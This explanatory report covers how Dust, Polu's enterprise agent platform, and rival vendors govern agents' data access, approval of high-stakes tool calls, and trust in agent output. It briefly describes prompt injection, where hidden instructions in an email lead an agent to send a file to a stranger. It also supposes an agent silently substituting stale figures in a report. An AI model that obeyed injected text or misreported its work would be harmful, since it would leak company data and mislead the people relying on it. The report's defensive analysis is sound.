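# Stanislas Polu on permissions, trust and data governance for enterprise AI agents

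## Who Stanislas Polu is and how Dust's agents reach company data

Stanislas Polu is a software engineer in Paris and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Dust, whose platform lets employees build AI agents and connect them to the data and software their employer already uses. An agent here is a language model with instructions, data and tools that carries out a task in several steps. A company that gives agents access to its files and systems has to decide what they may read, what they may do, and how far to trust their output. Polu has discussed these questions in interviews, and Dust's product reflects one set of answers.

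### From Stripe and OpenAI to Dust

Polu studied at École Polytechnique and Stanford, worked at Oracle, and then started a company with Gabriel Hubert, who is also his co-founder at Dust. The company grew to ten people before Stripe, the online payments company, bought it. me.sh's *Stanislas Polu*, a short online profile, dates his arrival at Stripe to February 2015. In MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalls watching Stripe grow from 150 people to 3,000, and he is fondest of the early period, when the company ran well with very little management. He attributes this partly to trust, because once a colleague took on a task, the others stopped checking on it, though he calls his wider theory of why this worked "slightly bullshit". He does not extend the same trust to agents, whose models he describes as superhuman at one task and hopeless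 at a slightly different one.

While still at Stripe, Polu looked at several ways into AI. He almost started a self-driving truck company, but he told Latent Space's *Agents @ Work* podcast that he was put off partly by the thought of waking up to find that a bug of his had killed a family. From September 2019 he spent three years at OpenAI working on mathematical reasoning. The idea was to pair a language model, which is inventive but makes mistakes, with a formal system, in which a proof is a computer program that a checker can verify. The model could guess freely because the checker would reject any invalid proof.

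Most office work has no such checker. No program can certify that a summary of forty customer calls is fair, or that an email should be sent. A company has to rely instead on access limits, human approval, and its own experience of how often an agent gets things right.

Polu left OpenAI in September 2022 and immediately started working on Dust, though Sequoia Capital's *Dust’s Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, an investor's interview with both founders, dates the company's founding to early 2023. Dust began as a tool for developers. It competed with LangChain, an open-source framework for building software on language models, but put more emphasis on a visual interface and on letting developers see what their programs were doing. In early 2023 the company turned to XP1, a browser extension that worked on the contents of web pages. By the Latent Space interview in November 2024, Dust had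 become a platform where a company's employees build their own agents.

Polu calls this a horizontal product, meaning one for every department. He concedes that it is harder to sell than a product for lawyers alone. Permissions are probably harder to manage too. The maker of a legal assistant knows roughly which documents the assistant will open and what it will do with them. Dust does not know this in advance, since one agent may serve recruiters and the next the finance team, so the customer's administrators have to set most of the limits.

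Dust announced a $40 million Series B on 18 May 2026. Abstract and Sequoia led the round, and Snowflake and Datadog took part, according to Tech.eu's *Dust raises $40M Series B to build the “multiplayer” operating system* (2026). The Next Web's *Dust raises $40M to push enterprise AI past the single-player era* put total funding above $60 million, including $16 million raised in June 2024. In its announcement, which Venture Capital Access Online (2026) carried, Dust claimed more than 3,000 customer organisations, 51,000 monthly active users and 300,000 agents. MLOps Community gave the same user and customer numbers on 12 June.

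Those totals average about 17 active users per organisation and nearly six agents per active user. A few very large customers may skew the averages, and the agent total appears to include every agent ever deployed, even some that nobody uses any more. Even so, a typical administrator probably has more agents than people to keep track of.

Nearly all the public evidence about these agents comes from people with a stake in them. Polu sells the product he describes, and Sequoia has invested in it. Anthropic's *Dust enables agents to go deeper at lower cost with Claude* is a customer story from a company that supplies Dust with models. The rest is mostly podcasts, a conference talk and Dust's unsigned product documentation. The documentation is good evidence of how the software should behave, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when customers use it. Polu is more persuasive when he concedes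 a weakness than when he claims a strength. For instance, he told MLOps Community that an agent could technically delete all of a project's shared files, and that Dust did not yet offer users a history of changes, although the underlying storage keeps old versions.

### From a connection to a question

For example, a sales team might want help preparing for renewal calls. The information it needs is in a few Slack channels, a Google Drive folder and the customer records in Salesforce.

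Before anyone else can act, an administrator has to set up a connection in the company's workspace, which is its whole Dust account, including its members, agents and data. A connection copies chosen content from another system into Dust and keeps the copy current. According to *Connections*, a page in Dust's product documentation, the administrator can choose individual Slack channels, Drive folders and Notion pages, and changes to the originals usually take a few minutes to reach Dust.

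The copy is incomplete. According to Dust's list of what agents can use, they cannot read most attachments in Slack channels, messages from other bots, or images in Drive documents. An agent may therefore report that a customer has not complained when the complaint is in a screenshot it could not read.

Employees can't use the copied content until the administrator puts it into a space, a container for data and tools. Dust's *Access Controls and Permissions* distinguishes open spaces, which every member of the workspace can use, from restricted ones, which only designated members can use. Content meant for everybody goes into a default space called Company Data. The administrator therefore controls what agents may read in two steps, first by choosing what to copy from Slack or Google Drive and then by choosing who can use the copy.

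Polu expects agents to be built by people close to the work, such as support managers or sales operations leads, whom he calls AI operators. The operator writes instructions in ordinary language, picks a model from a menu, and attaches data and tools. These choices also determine who can see and use the agent, because Dust limits access to members of the spaces it uses.

A colleague can then ask the agent a question in Dust or in Slack. Dust warns that when someone asks through a Slack channel, everyone in that channel can see the answer. The Slack connection copies messages into Dust as data, while a separate integration, called "Dust in Slack", lets people call agents from a channel.

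Dust's *Multiplayer AI* documentation describes triggers, which start an agent without a user's question, either on a schedule or when something happens in another program, such as a support ticket arriving. The agent may therefore start work with nobody watching.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

The agent can answer questions from the copied documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the text for relevant passages and gives them to the model to use in its answer. To read or change anything outside the copy, the agent makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as Salesforce. The model writes out the name of a tool and the values to fill in. Dust's software then sends the request and returns the reply to the model, which makes another call or writes its answer.

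Each outside program once needed its own custom integration for this. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, replaces much of that work with an open standard, which Anthropic released on 25 November 2024, as AI Engineer (2025) recounts. Two operations do most of the work:

- **List the tools.** The client, here Dust, asks a server what it offers. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in plain words, and the inputs it needs. A Salesforce server might offer one tool that looks up an account and another that updates it.
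- **Call a tool.** The client sends the name of one tool with its inputs filled in. The server carries out the request and returns the result.

A new version of the standard came out on 28 July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison considers it the most significant change since the launch. It makes the protocol stateless, so a server can handle each request without keeping information from earlier ones. Listing and calling work in essentially the same way.

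A request to look up an account and a request to overwrite it are the same kind of message. The software at either end determines whether a person must approve the overwrite, so the requirement depends on what the company has decided an agent may do. In Dust, administrators can mark an action, such as sending an email, as high-stakes, and the agent then needs a user's confirmation to take it.

Dust's engineers also work under a rule that people and agents should be able to do all the same things in Dust, Polu told MLOps Community. He presents this as a discipline for designing features that suit both. It also makes permissions and approvals more important, because a company cannot count on a missing feature to restrict an agent.

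Dust's agents originally made three tool calls per run by default and eight at most, and Polu told Anthropic that they were reaching the limit and returning truncated results. Dust rebuilt the system to allow up to 24. Some research agents now run for ten minutes or more, drawing on data warehouses, the web and internal sources before they produce a report. To judge how far to trust that report, a reader would have to review the calls, which some places don't show. Polu points out that GitHub, for example, shows neither the model's reasoning nor the tools it used, which is one reason he tries to get people to open the session in Dust.

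Agents can reach Slack, Google Drive and several other systems either through a synchronised copy or through live tools that Dust connects by MCP. Polu now leans towards tools. He sees retrieval as a product of the time when models could take in little text at once, and thinks it is now simpler to give an agent the same search tools an employee uses and accept the wait. This considerably changes the job of setting permissions, because an agent using a synchronised copy can find only what the administrator chose to copy, while one using a live tool can find whatever the account behind the tool can open, which may be much more.

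Dust now also works as an MCP server, so other AI programs can reach a workspace's knowledge, conversations and files without anyone opening Dust. An administrator who considers only what Dust's own agents can access will miss these programs.

### An agent that works with several people

Polu's usual example of an agent at work is preparing for his own company's weekly meeting. On Monday morning somebody starts an agent, which creates a pod, a project where several people and agents share files, tasks and conversations. The agent opens a session for each slide, pulls in revenue and customer figures and the week's product work, and drafts the slide. Then it messages the person responsible and asks what to add. On Tuesday it reminds anyone who has not finished, and about two hours before the meeting it puts the slides together. French Tech Journal's *Your Next Coworker Won’t Be Human. Dust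 Thinks That’s Just the Beginning* describes a version in which the agent contacts eight team leaders and a manager has to sign off the finished presentation.

He expects more work to take this form. He estimates that today's agents can handle tasks of up to half a day, which one person can steer. A week-long task usually involves several teams, and he argues that the agent will coordinate the work while several people correct its course.

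Each session in a pod has its own files, and the pod also has files that all its sessions share. A slide starts out in its owner's session, and the owner can ask the agent to move it to the shared files. Other people in the pod can then read and change it with their own agents. Polu grants that this is risky but finds it acceptable because colleagues can already edit one another's documents in Google Drive. That comparison holds for the slides themselves but is less reassuring about the figures on them, which an agent may have fetched from systems that some people in the pod cannot open.

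## Deciding which data an agent may reach

Early on, Polu was optimistic that the companies that work best in future would make most internal information available to their staff, and he thought such companies would also suit AI assistants. In *Dust Founders Bet Foundation Models Will Change How Companies Work*, a podcast interview that the venture capital firm Madrona (2024) released on 7 February, he called Dust "not a great fit" for companies with granular access control. His example was a small folder inside a Google Drive to which somebody manually adds readers case by case.

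Polu's view came partly from Stripe, where he remembers people having a lot of trust and the information they needed. He later told MLOps Community that the company's open email lists helped because someone reading across them would notice two colleagues in different parts of the company discussing the same subject and tell them to talk.

He also had a practical reason, telling Madrona that Dust often beat products built for a single department because its assistants could draw on Slack and Notion as well as, say, the customer support system. In the same interview, Hubert gave the example of counting active users in Ireland. An agent needs the production database to do this, but also the half-page document in which another team has defined an active user.

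The example is convincing, but the lesson from Stripe applies less well to agents. People see only what they happen to read on an open email list, so a misfiled salary sheet can go unnoticed for years. An agent that searches everything may find the sheet the first time somebody asks about pay. So a company that wants to match Stripe's openness has to know much better what its open folders contain.

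### What had changed by 2026

By June 2026 Polu was presenting control as a reason to buy Dust. When MLOps Community asked him why a company shouldn't just use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent that works on a user's own computer, he cited collaboration, governance, and the freedom to change model supplier.

Polu said Dust tries to do better than Claude at controlling how tools and skills (reusable instructions for agents) are distributed, and at limiting some data to some users. He wants these restrictions "transitively managed", meaning that a limit on data should carry over to whatever people build on that data, so that employees discover only the agents and skills they may use. He compared Cowork, where people passed skills around outside any central system, to the "Far West". He conceded that governance matters more to some companies than to others.

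Polu still argues for broad access, telling French Tech Journal in 2026 that models need access to a company's infrastructure to be useful there. Dust's controls also remain fairly coarse. Its Business plan allows up to five spaces and its Enterprise plan up to 100, so a company with several hundred individually shared folders could not give each its own space. The company he described in 2024 would probably still find Dust a poor fit, though Dust is now better suited to a company that wants to keep finance apart from sales.

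### Roles, groups and spaces

Dust gives everyone in a workspace one of three roles. Admins control everything, including security and billing. Managers can invite people and decide which groups may create or publish agents, while members have no administrative access by default. Finer permissions go to groups, which admins create by hand or import from the company's identity provider, the system that manages employee logins.

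Someone who belongs to two groups has every permission that either group grants. An administrator therefore can't restrict a contractor by adding them to a stricter group, and has to find and remove each unwanted grant instead. By default, everyone in a new workspace can create and publish agents, invite people by email and share by public link.

In Dust, spaces control which data an agent may reach. Admins cannot restrict the default Company Data space. In a restricted space, only admins can add content from a connection, but any member can add folders and websites.

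Under the transitive rule Polu described, an agent that uses both the finance space and the legal space should be available only to people who belong to both. This is safe, but it works against the cross-department answers that he and Hubert wanted in 2024, because each restricted source added to an agent can reduce the number of people who may use it.

Hubert told VentureBeat that Dust has a "native permissioning layer" that separates the right to reach data from the right to use an agent. For spaces, this separation is only partial, since an employee can have access to the data without having a particular agent, but cannot use the agent without belonging to its spaces.

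Outside programs connect with API keys, which have a scope instead of a role. Administrators used to have to limit a key to a single space or give it access to the whole workspace, which Dust's *API Keys Can Now Be Scoped to Multiple Spaces* calls too permissive. A key can now cover only selected spaces, such as finance and legal. Administrators should check old keys as carefully as space membership, since a program with a workspace-wide key can reach far more data than most employees can.

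### What happens to Google Drive's own rules

A document in Google Drive has source permissions, the access rules of the system it came from. Dust's Drive connection works through a single Google account, and Dust recommends creating a dedicated one. The connection can copy only what that account can open. An administrator picks folders, and Dust copies the supported files in them and all their subfolders. The administrator can't pick individual files, so choosing a broad HR folder may bring in a subfolder that only a few people should read.

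Dust's documentation suggests that spaces replace source permissions, though Dust never states this outright. The documentation describes no check on whether the person asking a question could open the original file. Once the content is in a space, access to it depends on membership of that space.

Anthropic gives a more reassuring account in its customer story about Dust, writing that each agent stays within the data and tools its "user is cleared for". This is true of clearance in Dust, but a security officer who took it to mean clearance in Google Drive could approve a connection that exposes files to the wrong people.

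Other vendors do carry over the original access rules. According to Notion's *Google Drive AI Connector*, people can search for a Drive file only if they have access to it directly or through a group. Notion therefore depends on how Google represents access. Its connector doesn't support target audiences, a Google feature for sharing with a named set of people, so someone who can access a file only through a target audience won't find it in Notion.

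### A salary folder

Suppose a company has 200 employees, all of whom use Dust, and keeps its salary data in a Drive folder that five people can open. The table shows who could get that data through an agent.

| How the agent reaches the folder | Who can get the salaries | If one of the five loses access in Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Copied to an open space | All 200 | They can still ask the agent |
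| Copied to a restricted space | Every member of the space | They can still ask until someone removes them from the space |
| Live tool with a shared account that can open the folder | Everyone who can use the tool | They can still ask while they can use the tool |
| Live tool with personal accounts | The five | The agent can no longer read the folder for them |

The open space gives 195 people access to salaries they could not see before, without anyone breaking a rule. The simplest protection is to make sure the Google account that Dust uses cannot open the folder, so Dust has no way to copy it.

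The members of a restricted space can match the original five on the first day. After that, the company has two lists to maintain, and they will diverge as people change jobs. If both lists come from the same group in the identity provider, one change updates both. Administrators choose the members of restricted spaces, so the company should also count administrators among the people who could get in.

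Personal accounts are the safest way to limit which data an agent can reach. Dust has each employee connect their own account, and the tool can then reach only what that account can. All 200 employees could run the same agent, but it would find salaries only for the five whose accounts have access to them. A shared account gives everyone the same access and records every action under one name.

However, Dust uses personal credentials only when their owner started the run, by sending a message or creating a trigger. They don't work for Slack workflows, calls made with a workspace API key, or conversations that an agent opens by itself. Polu's weekly meeting agent opens its own session for each slide, so it seems to need shared accounts to fetch its revenue figures. A company can rely less on each person's permissions as an agent organises more work among several people.

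Personal credentials can also expose data to a group, because a trigger that posts directly into a pod keeps its creator's credentials. If one of the five set up a monthly pay report in a pod of 20 people, at least 15 of them could read figures from a folder they cannot open.

### Whose access the agent should use

Vendors have settled on three main designs, and several products mix them.

**The agent acts as the user.** According to Mistral's *How can I share my connected data with another workspace member?*, each employee sets up their own connector to a system such as Google Drive, and that system's permissions determine which files they can reach. OpenAI also applies the source system's permissions to its workspace agents, along with the roles in a company's ChatGPT workspace, but authorised people can publish agents with shared connections.

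Security staff will like this design because it adds no second set of permissions to maintain, but the agent needs a user to act as. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why acting as the user fails. Agents now respond to events long after the person who made the request has logged off. And when three engineers and a product manager steer an agent together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones.

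**The agent has its own identity.** In Claude Tag, which puts Claude into shared Slack channels, the agent has its own account in each system it uses. Administrators set its access for the whole workspace and can change it for each channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity across all public channels. An employee who can't open a code repository can still have Claude read it if the channel's settings allow that.

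Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* describes the same trade-off with an agent called BudgetBot. The finance team gives it access to private budget pages and shares it with department heads, who can then get anything from a quick summary to the full text of pages they can't open. Removing someone from a private page doesn't stop them from asking about it through an agent that can still read it. If the agent can edit the page, they can also have the agent change it.

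This design suits automation and makes access easy to shut off. Revoking a Claude Tag identity ends its access everywhere it was used, and each system logs the agent's actions under the agent's own name. The danger is that someone gives the agent too much access. Anthropic notes that administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. It also reports that the teams who get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. Companies can't fully do both, and for salaries or legal files they should choose the stricter limit.

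In Dust, access to copied data depends on the space that holds it, and Claude Tag's channels work partly in the same way. An administrator has one boundary to check instead of thousands of file permissions. People can build any number of agents inside a space without anyone reviewing each agent's access.

The drawback is that everyone in the container has equal access to everything in it. Administrators can reduce the problem by making more and smaller spaces, up to the limit of their plan, but then builders have to ask for access more often. Hubert told Madrona that even fewer people control access to a company's data than build assistants, and that builders need a way to reach those people and make a case for access.

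Most companies on Dust could reasonably use an open space for material that any employee can already read, restricted spaces for departments, and personal accounts for access to the few folders where a leak would do real harm. Most automated work could not then reach those folders, which is acceptable for data as sensitive as payroll.

### When other people can read the answer

All three designs decide what an agent may read, but its answer may reach people who aren't allowed to see that data. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent that uses the officer's credentials to a Slack channel, and a junior analyst asks it about the compensation budget. Because the officer is allowed to open the salary files, the agent reads them and posts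 an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

Before the agent retrieves anything, Kolhe would work out who will see the answer, and then let the agent read only what all of those people may see. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) had already called for access control that takes account of the participants. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software for this purpose. Some of his evidence is weaker than his example. He cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, but checking the members of a Slack channel would not have stopped the outsiders in those cases, who tricked agents into sending them data or impersonated users.

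Under this remedy, an agent in a channel of 100 people could use only what all 100 may read, so one new intern could make it much less useful. Someone who joins the channel later can also scroll back to answers the agent wrote for a smaller audience.

Anthropic plans to add a check to Claude Tag so that Claude acts only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allow it. This would stop the analyst from getting the salaries by asking Claude, but the analyst could still read the answer if the channel's settings covered the salary files and the chief financial officer asked.

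Hubert has suggested giving users partial access instead. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that access to a file used to be a matter of yes or no, but that an assistant might open a file its user is not allowed to open and summarise it without the critical parts, so that the user still learns what they need for their work. He added that the way companies store documents today provides no way to specify this. Dust's documentation describes no such feature. Notion's BudgetBot comes closest, but it can hand over the full document.

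The idea is attractive because people often need a decision from a document and not its details. But the model would have to judge what counts as critical each time, and a determined user could keep rephrasing the question. Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal confidential information together. Suppose a manager learns that five engineers earn €60,000 on average, and that the average rises to €62,000 when a sixth joins. The manager can then work out that the sixth earns €72,000 (6 × 62,000 − 5 × 60,000). For now it is safer for someone with access to the file to write the summary and put that in the open space.

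## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent that reads only what it should can still email the wrong customer or overwrite a good record. Dust's main protection against this is to require the user's confirmation before an agent takes a high-stakes action. When Polu described this rule to MLOps Community in June 2026, he gave the example of sending an email and called the reasons obvious.

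The need for approval is obvious for customer email, since nobody can take back a message that a customer has read. It is harder to decide whether a calendar change, a draft, or a post in an internal Slack channel should need approval. If all of these do, employees may soon click without reading, but if none do, the company may first hear of mistakes from its customers.

### Dust's four levels

Dust has let administrators choose how much confirmation each MCP tool needs since November 2025, when *Customizable tool approval settings for MCP tools* (2025) announced three levels. Dust added a fourth in January 2026 (*Medium stake tools with per-agent approval history*, 2026), and its Gmail tools use all four.

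| Level | What the user has to do | Gmail example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Confirm every time | Send an email |
| Medium | Confirm once for each agent and recipient | Write a draft |
| Low | Confirm, with the option to turn off later requests | Delete a draft |
| Never ask | Nothing | Read messages |

Users can give lasting approval for low- and medium-stakes actions, but not for high-stakes ones. Administrators can change any tool's stakes level, so a company could let its agents send email without asking anyone.

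Medium is the default for Gmail drafts, Slack posts and changes to Google Calendar events. This seems too lenient for Slack. Nobody receives a draft until someone sends it, but colleagues can read a Slack post immediately. Dust also keeps the approval history for each agent, so someone who approves an agent's harmless first post may also be approving its later ones. A company that shares Slack channels with customers should probably raise posting to high.

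Other vendors mostly require approval for writing but not for reading. OpenAI's workspace agents need approval for write actions by default. GitLab lets its agents read freely but has them ask before they write or delete. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

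This line is easy to explain and audit, but it treats a small correction and a mass deletion alike. Dust's levels can match an action's consequences more closely, if administrators have time to set them. The two connectors for Lokalise, a translation service, alone add 49 tools. Dust lets administrators change the levels of many tools together, which saves time but makes it easy to loosen the rules for too many. It would be safer to start with approval for every write action and then relax the requirement for individual tools as complaints come in.

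### Where an approval request can appear

The program people use an agent in also limits how well they can supervise it. Polu said Dust can build a fairly good approval request in Slack, but not in GitHub, where conversations consist of text comments. He thought it would make no sense for an agent to comment on an issue telling somebody to click and approve a tool.

He therefore treats such programs as entry points and tries to bring people into Dust for the rest of the work. This benefits Dust commercially, but the constraint is real. GitHub is a reasonable place to ask an agent a question about code, but a task that may end in an email to a customer is better started in Slack or Dust.

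Programs that call Dust's agents through MCP had a similar problem. Until late 2026, they received the same empty message whether an agent was still working or had paused for approval. Dust now returns a list of the tool calls that are waiting, but the user still has to open Dust to approve or reject them.

In a blog post, Changkun Ou blames part of this on MCP, which has no standard mechanism for approvals graded by risk, so every client builds its own. For example, Dust flags its MCP tools for deleting conversations and pods as destructive, but users get a confirmation prompt only if their client supports one.

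### When nobody is there to approve

A trigger can start an agent at eight in the morning, before anyone is at work. Dust's guide to triggers and Dust's *Schedules* explain how to set this up, but neither covers approval requests. A paused agent waits until its user acts in Dust, so a scheduled agent that reaches a high-stakes action most likely does the same. Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions* is more explicit and tells users to check their chat history for scheduled runs awaiting approval.

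Having the agent wait for approval is the safe choice, but somebody has to notice the request. By default, a scheduled run appears only in the conversation history of the person who created the trigger, so a request may go unanswered for a week if that person is on holiday. Dust added a sound alert for approval requests in July 2026, but it is off by default, according to Releasebot's *Dust Release Notes* (2026).

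Suppose a sales team wants an agent to send renewal reminders every morning. An administrator could set email sending to "never ask", but that setting applies to the tool, so other agents that use it could probably send email without approval too. It would be better for the agent to write drafts and a salesperson to send them. If drafting is set to the medium level, the agent would still pause for each new customer, but lowering the level would fix that at little risk.

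### The same powers for people and agents

Dust has a rule that people and agents should be able to do the same things, which Polu calls the "bidirectional harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its tool calls. In his example, agents must be able to read the task list in a pod, add and edit tasks, and start work on them, even though the list looks like a feature for people. He hopes it will gradually become unclear whether a person or an agent did a piece of work.

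Dust's *Agent tools* states the rule as "everything a human can do, an agent can do". By default, agents can invite and remove a pod's members, open a restricted pod to the whole workspace, and delete files. The page describes no approval step for any of these actions. The main limit is that an agent can do only what its user could do, so it can change a pod's membership or visibility only if its user is an editor of that pod. Dust's *Pods overview* words the rule slightly more softly, but adds that agents can work "with or without a person in the loop".

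Requiring confirmation for high-stakes actions is an exception to the rule. An agent has to ask before sending an email, although an employee doesn't. Only a person must be able to give that approval, because confirmation would mean little if one agent could approve another's email.

Dust lists no pod tool for approving a request, but its programming interface has a call that approves or rejects an agent's action. A developer could use it to put an approval button in another program or, unless Dust prevents this, to approve every action automatically. A company should find out which of its programs use the call before treating every recorded approval as a person's decision.

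Dust's process for changing agents fits the rule better. When someone asks Dust in a conversation to create or update agents, the agent can do all the preparation, and each proposed change appears as a card that the person can accept or decline.

Polu hopes that work done by people and work done by agents will become hard to tell apart, but this is less compatible with supervision. A manager who doesn't know whether a colleague or an agent wrote a contract summary can't judge how carefully to check it. Colleagues may stop caring who did the work, but the company should still record whether it was a person or an agent.

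### Where people decide in the weekly meeting

In Polu's example of a weekly meeting, people make only a few decisions. Somebody starts the agent, and each slide's owner decides what the slide should highlight and when it is ready for the shared files. The agent does the rest, including fetching the figures from Metabase, a data analysis tool, and combining the slides.

In French Tech Journal's version, a manager approves the result. Polu's own account ends when the presentation is ready, and he describes the process as mostly automatic.

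The sign-off is worth keeping because each owner checks only one slide before the agent combines them, so nobody has compared the revenue on one with the customer numbers on another. A mistake would do little harm in an internal meeting, where someone would probably notice it. If a company prepared an investor report this way, somebody should also check the figures against their source.

Dust's approval levels would not help much here because the agent mostly reads data, drafts slides and messages colleagues, and little of that would normally count as high-stakes. So people have to build the important decisions into the process themselves.

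### What people can undo

Polu was fairly relaxed about agents changing shared files. He said an agent can usually reverse its own edit because the old text is still in its context. He conceded one bad case, an agent deleting all of a pod's shared files, but he doesn't think it happens much and said Dust could restore them from its storage.

That is an impression rather than a count. It also leaves the customer dependent on Dust, because in June users could not see earlier versions themselves. Dust has since partly fixed this by adding a version history to its documents. People can also edit a Frame, the kind of interactive page that Dust uses for its own slides, as a draft and discard it. Deleting a whole pod through MCP is still permanent. Only pod editors and administrators can do it, and Dust blocks the deletion while agents or skills use the pod's data.

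To use its employees' attention well, a company should require approval for actions nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a pod, and let agents proceed with work that a user can easily undo. Dust's add-in for Word and Excel works roughly like this, since users can choose "always approve" and still undo the agent's edits with Ctrl+Z.

Dust's defaults follow the principle only loosely. Deleting a SharePoint page always requires approval, even though the page goes to a recycle bin. But once an agent has approval to post in Slack, it can keep posting.

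Undoing a mistake also depends on noticing it in time. An employee can correct a wrong renewal date in Salesforce in seconds, but a salesperson may already have called the customer because of it. Reversible actions therefore still need occasional spot checks, more often if the agent has been less reliable.

### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to requiring approval is that people who get many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That could mean users approve carelessly, or that they check carefully and the agent is usually right. A company could find out which is true of its own users by occasionally inserting an obviously wrong request and counting how many people approve it.

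Approval requests can add up quickly. By default, events in another program can set off the same Dust trigger up to 42 times in 24 hours. If each run ends with an email that needs approval, one person could face 42 requests a day. Reading each for a minute would take 42 minutes, but approving them all unread would take about two. Many people will do that, especially if the first 200 emails were fine.

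Ou considers this a security weakness as well as a nuisance, citing a warning in a guide from the software company Rippling that attackers may flood reviewers with alerts. Approval is still useful, but reviewers should be asked less often and about more serious actions, because someone who gets two requests a week will probably read both.

Polu did not discuss this problem when he spoke with MLOps Community, but Dust's medium level partly solves it by replacing repeated approval requests with a single one. The drawback is that the user approves later actions without seeing them. This works well for drafts to a familiar customer, but less well when the content matters more than the recipient.

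Dust has also added a request that can pause an agent once a message has used 600 credits and ask whether to continue, which is a check on usage rather than on risk to data. Administrators and managers can turn it off for agents they trust, and probably should where it mainly gets people used to clicking "continue".

Approval matters more when an agent reads text from outsiders. A document or email may contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. If those instructions are to email a file to a stranger, a request to approve this high-stakes action gives the user a chance to stop it.

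Dust also offers a built-in check for such instructions, and another that stops agents from passing API keys or payment card numbers to tools. Administrators have to turn both on, and can choose whether they block a suspicious run or only record it. The check for hidden instructions requires a credit-based plan and costs extra. Companies whose agents read incoming email or support tickets should still turn it on, because a tired employee can't be relied on to stop a harmful action.

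### Longer tasks with several people

Polu has distinguished assistants, which leave agency with the person they help, from juniors, who are given some agency of their own. Having a person approve each email suits an assistant, but people usually soon stop supervising a junior colleague that closely. Polu expects agents to take on work more like a junior's.

His half-day limit for today's agents came from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. The limit applied mostly to coding, and it has become outdated quickly since June 2026, as the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But METR's best-known measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a company shouldn't assume it can leave tasks of that length unchecked.

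Polu expects the agent to coordinate week-long tasks while several people steer. He admitted he had no clear answer on how work should pass between them, partly because models are still uneven.

Approval is harder when several people share it. In a week-long product launch, a lawyer might approve the wording of an email and a sales manager the list of recipients, without either noticing that the email promises a discount that finance has refused. Polu is probably right that long tasks need several people, but one of them should be responsible for the whole result and have the authority to stop the agent.

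Agents working together may also copy one another's mistakes. Agents in a pod can see one another's work because they can search its conversations as well as its files. Suppose an agent can't find this week's support figures for a slide and uses last week's without saying so, and the slide's owner accepts the result. Another agent may read that conversation and do the same with revenue figures. Neither substitution would trigger an approval request. An owner who catches the first one should correct the slide and remove the conversation from the pod, so that other agents don't learn from it.

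## Deciding when to trust an agent, and its vendor, with real work

Approvals and spot checks take up employees' time, and an agent that needs too many of them isn't worth having. Polu told Anthropic, "You can't save time with AI you don't trust." He wanted Dust's agents to be accurate enough for companies to give them real work as well as questions.

Whether he is right depends on how long checking takes. Say a salesperson needs two minutes to update a customer record by hand, and 30 seconds to check one that an agent has updated. For 1,000 records a week, the agent replaces about 33 hours of typing with a little over eight hours of checking, so the company saves 25 hours without having to trust the agent. But if an agent summarises forty customer calls, anyone who distrusts the summary has to listen to the calls, so the agent saves them no time.

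Hubert has a looser standard than Polu. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that he doesn't need a model to be right 100% of the time, only to give him a draft that saves him a lot of time. That is enough for emails and slides, which somebody will read anyway, but Polu's standard matters for work that a company wants to stop reviewing.

### What each added "nine" is worth

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Polu used this idea with MLOps Community to answer the objection that nobody needs a PhD-level model to fill in Salesforce. He said a better model might add a nine, and that people then go from checking the work, to checking it every week, to never filling in a Salesforce record again.

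He gave no figures for when a company should move from one stage to the next. The table shows what each nine means for 1,000 records a week and for tasks in which every tool call must succeed.

| Success rate | Wrong records, if the rate is per record | Chance that 8 calls all succeed, if the rate is per call | Chance that 24 calls all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 a week | 92% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 1 a week | 99% | 98% |
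| 99.99% | 1 in ten weeks | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% spares the company nine wrong records a week. If each takes ten minutes to fix, that saves an hour and a half. Checking a weekly sample of 50 records instead of every record saves nearly eight hours. Most of the gain therefore comes from checking fewer records, which supports Polu's case for using the best model even on dull work.

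A small sample can't show whether the agent still deserves trust. If its accuracy slipped from 99.9% to 99%, a sample of 50 records would still contain no errors about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one record in 1,000 wrong, someone has to check about 3,000 records and find no mistakes. For fewer than one in 10,000, the number rises to about 30,000. At 1,000 records a week, that means checking every record for 30 weeks, and by then the company has probably changed the model.

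The figures for several calls also assume that failures are independent, but real agents can do better or worse than those figures. An agent may notice that a call has failed and try again. But if it picks the wrong customer at the start, every later call may run without error and still be for the wrong customer. Polu told Latent Space that nothing is worse than a tool call with slightly wrong inputs, because it throws off the whole interaction.

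The nines also don't measure how serious an error is. A misspelt job title and a wrong renewal price count as one error each. People can only count the errors they notice, so an agent that invents plausible phone numbers may appear to make no errors until somebody dials one. A company should set its target by the worst mistake the agent could plausibly make, and keep requiring confirmation for high-stakes actions even when the agent's record looks good.

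### From scripts to longer runs

In 2024 Polu thought AutoGPT, an early program that let a model plan its own work, was exciting but tended to get lost. He told Latent Space that Dust was starting with simple workflows because those worked. They used a couple of tools in an order spelled out in the instructions, such as taking a particular page, doing a particular search and giving the result in a specified format. When builders gave a model a vague goal and 16 tools, it made mistakes.

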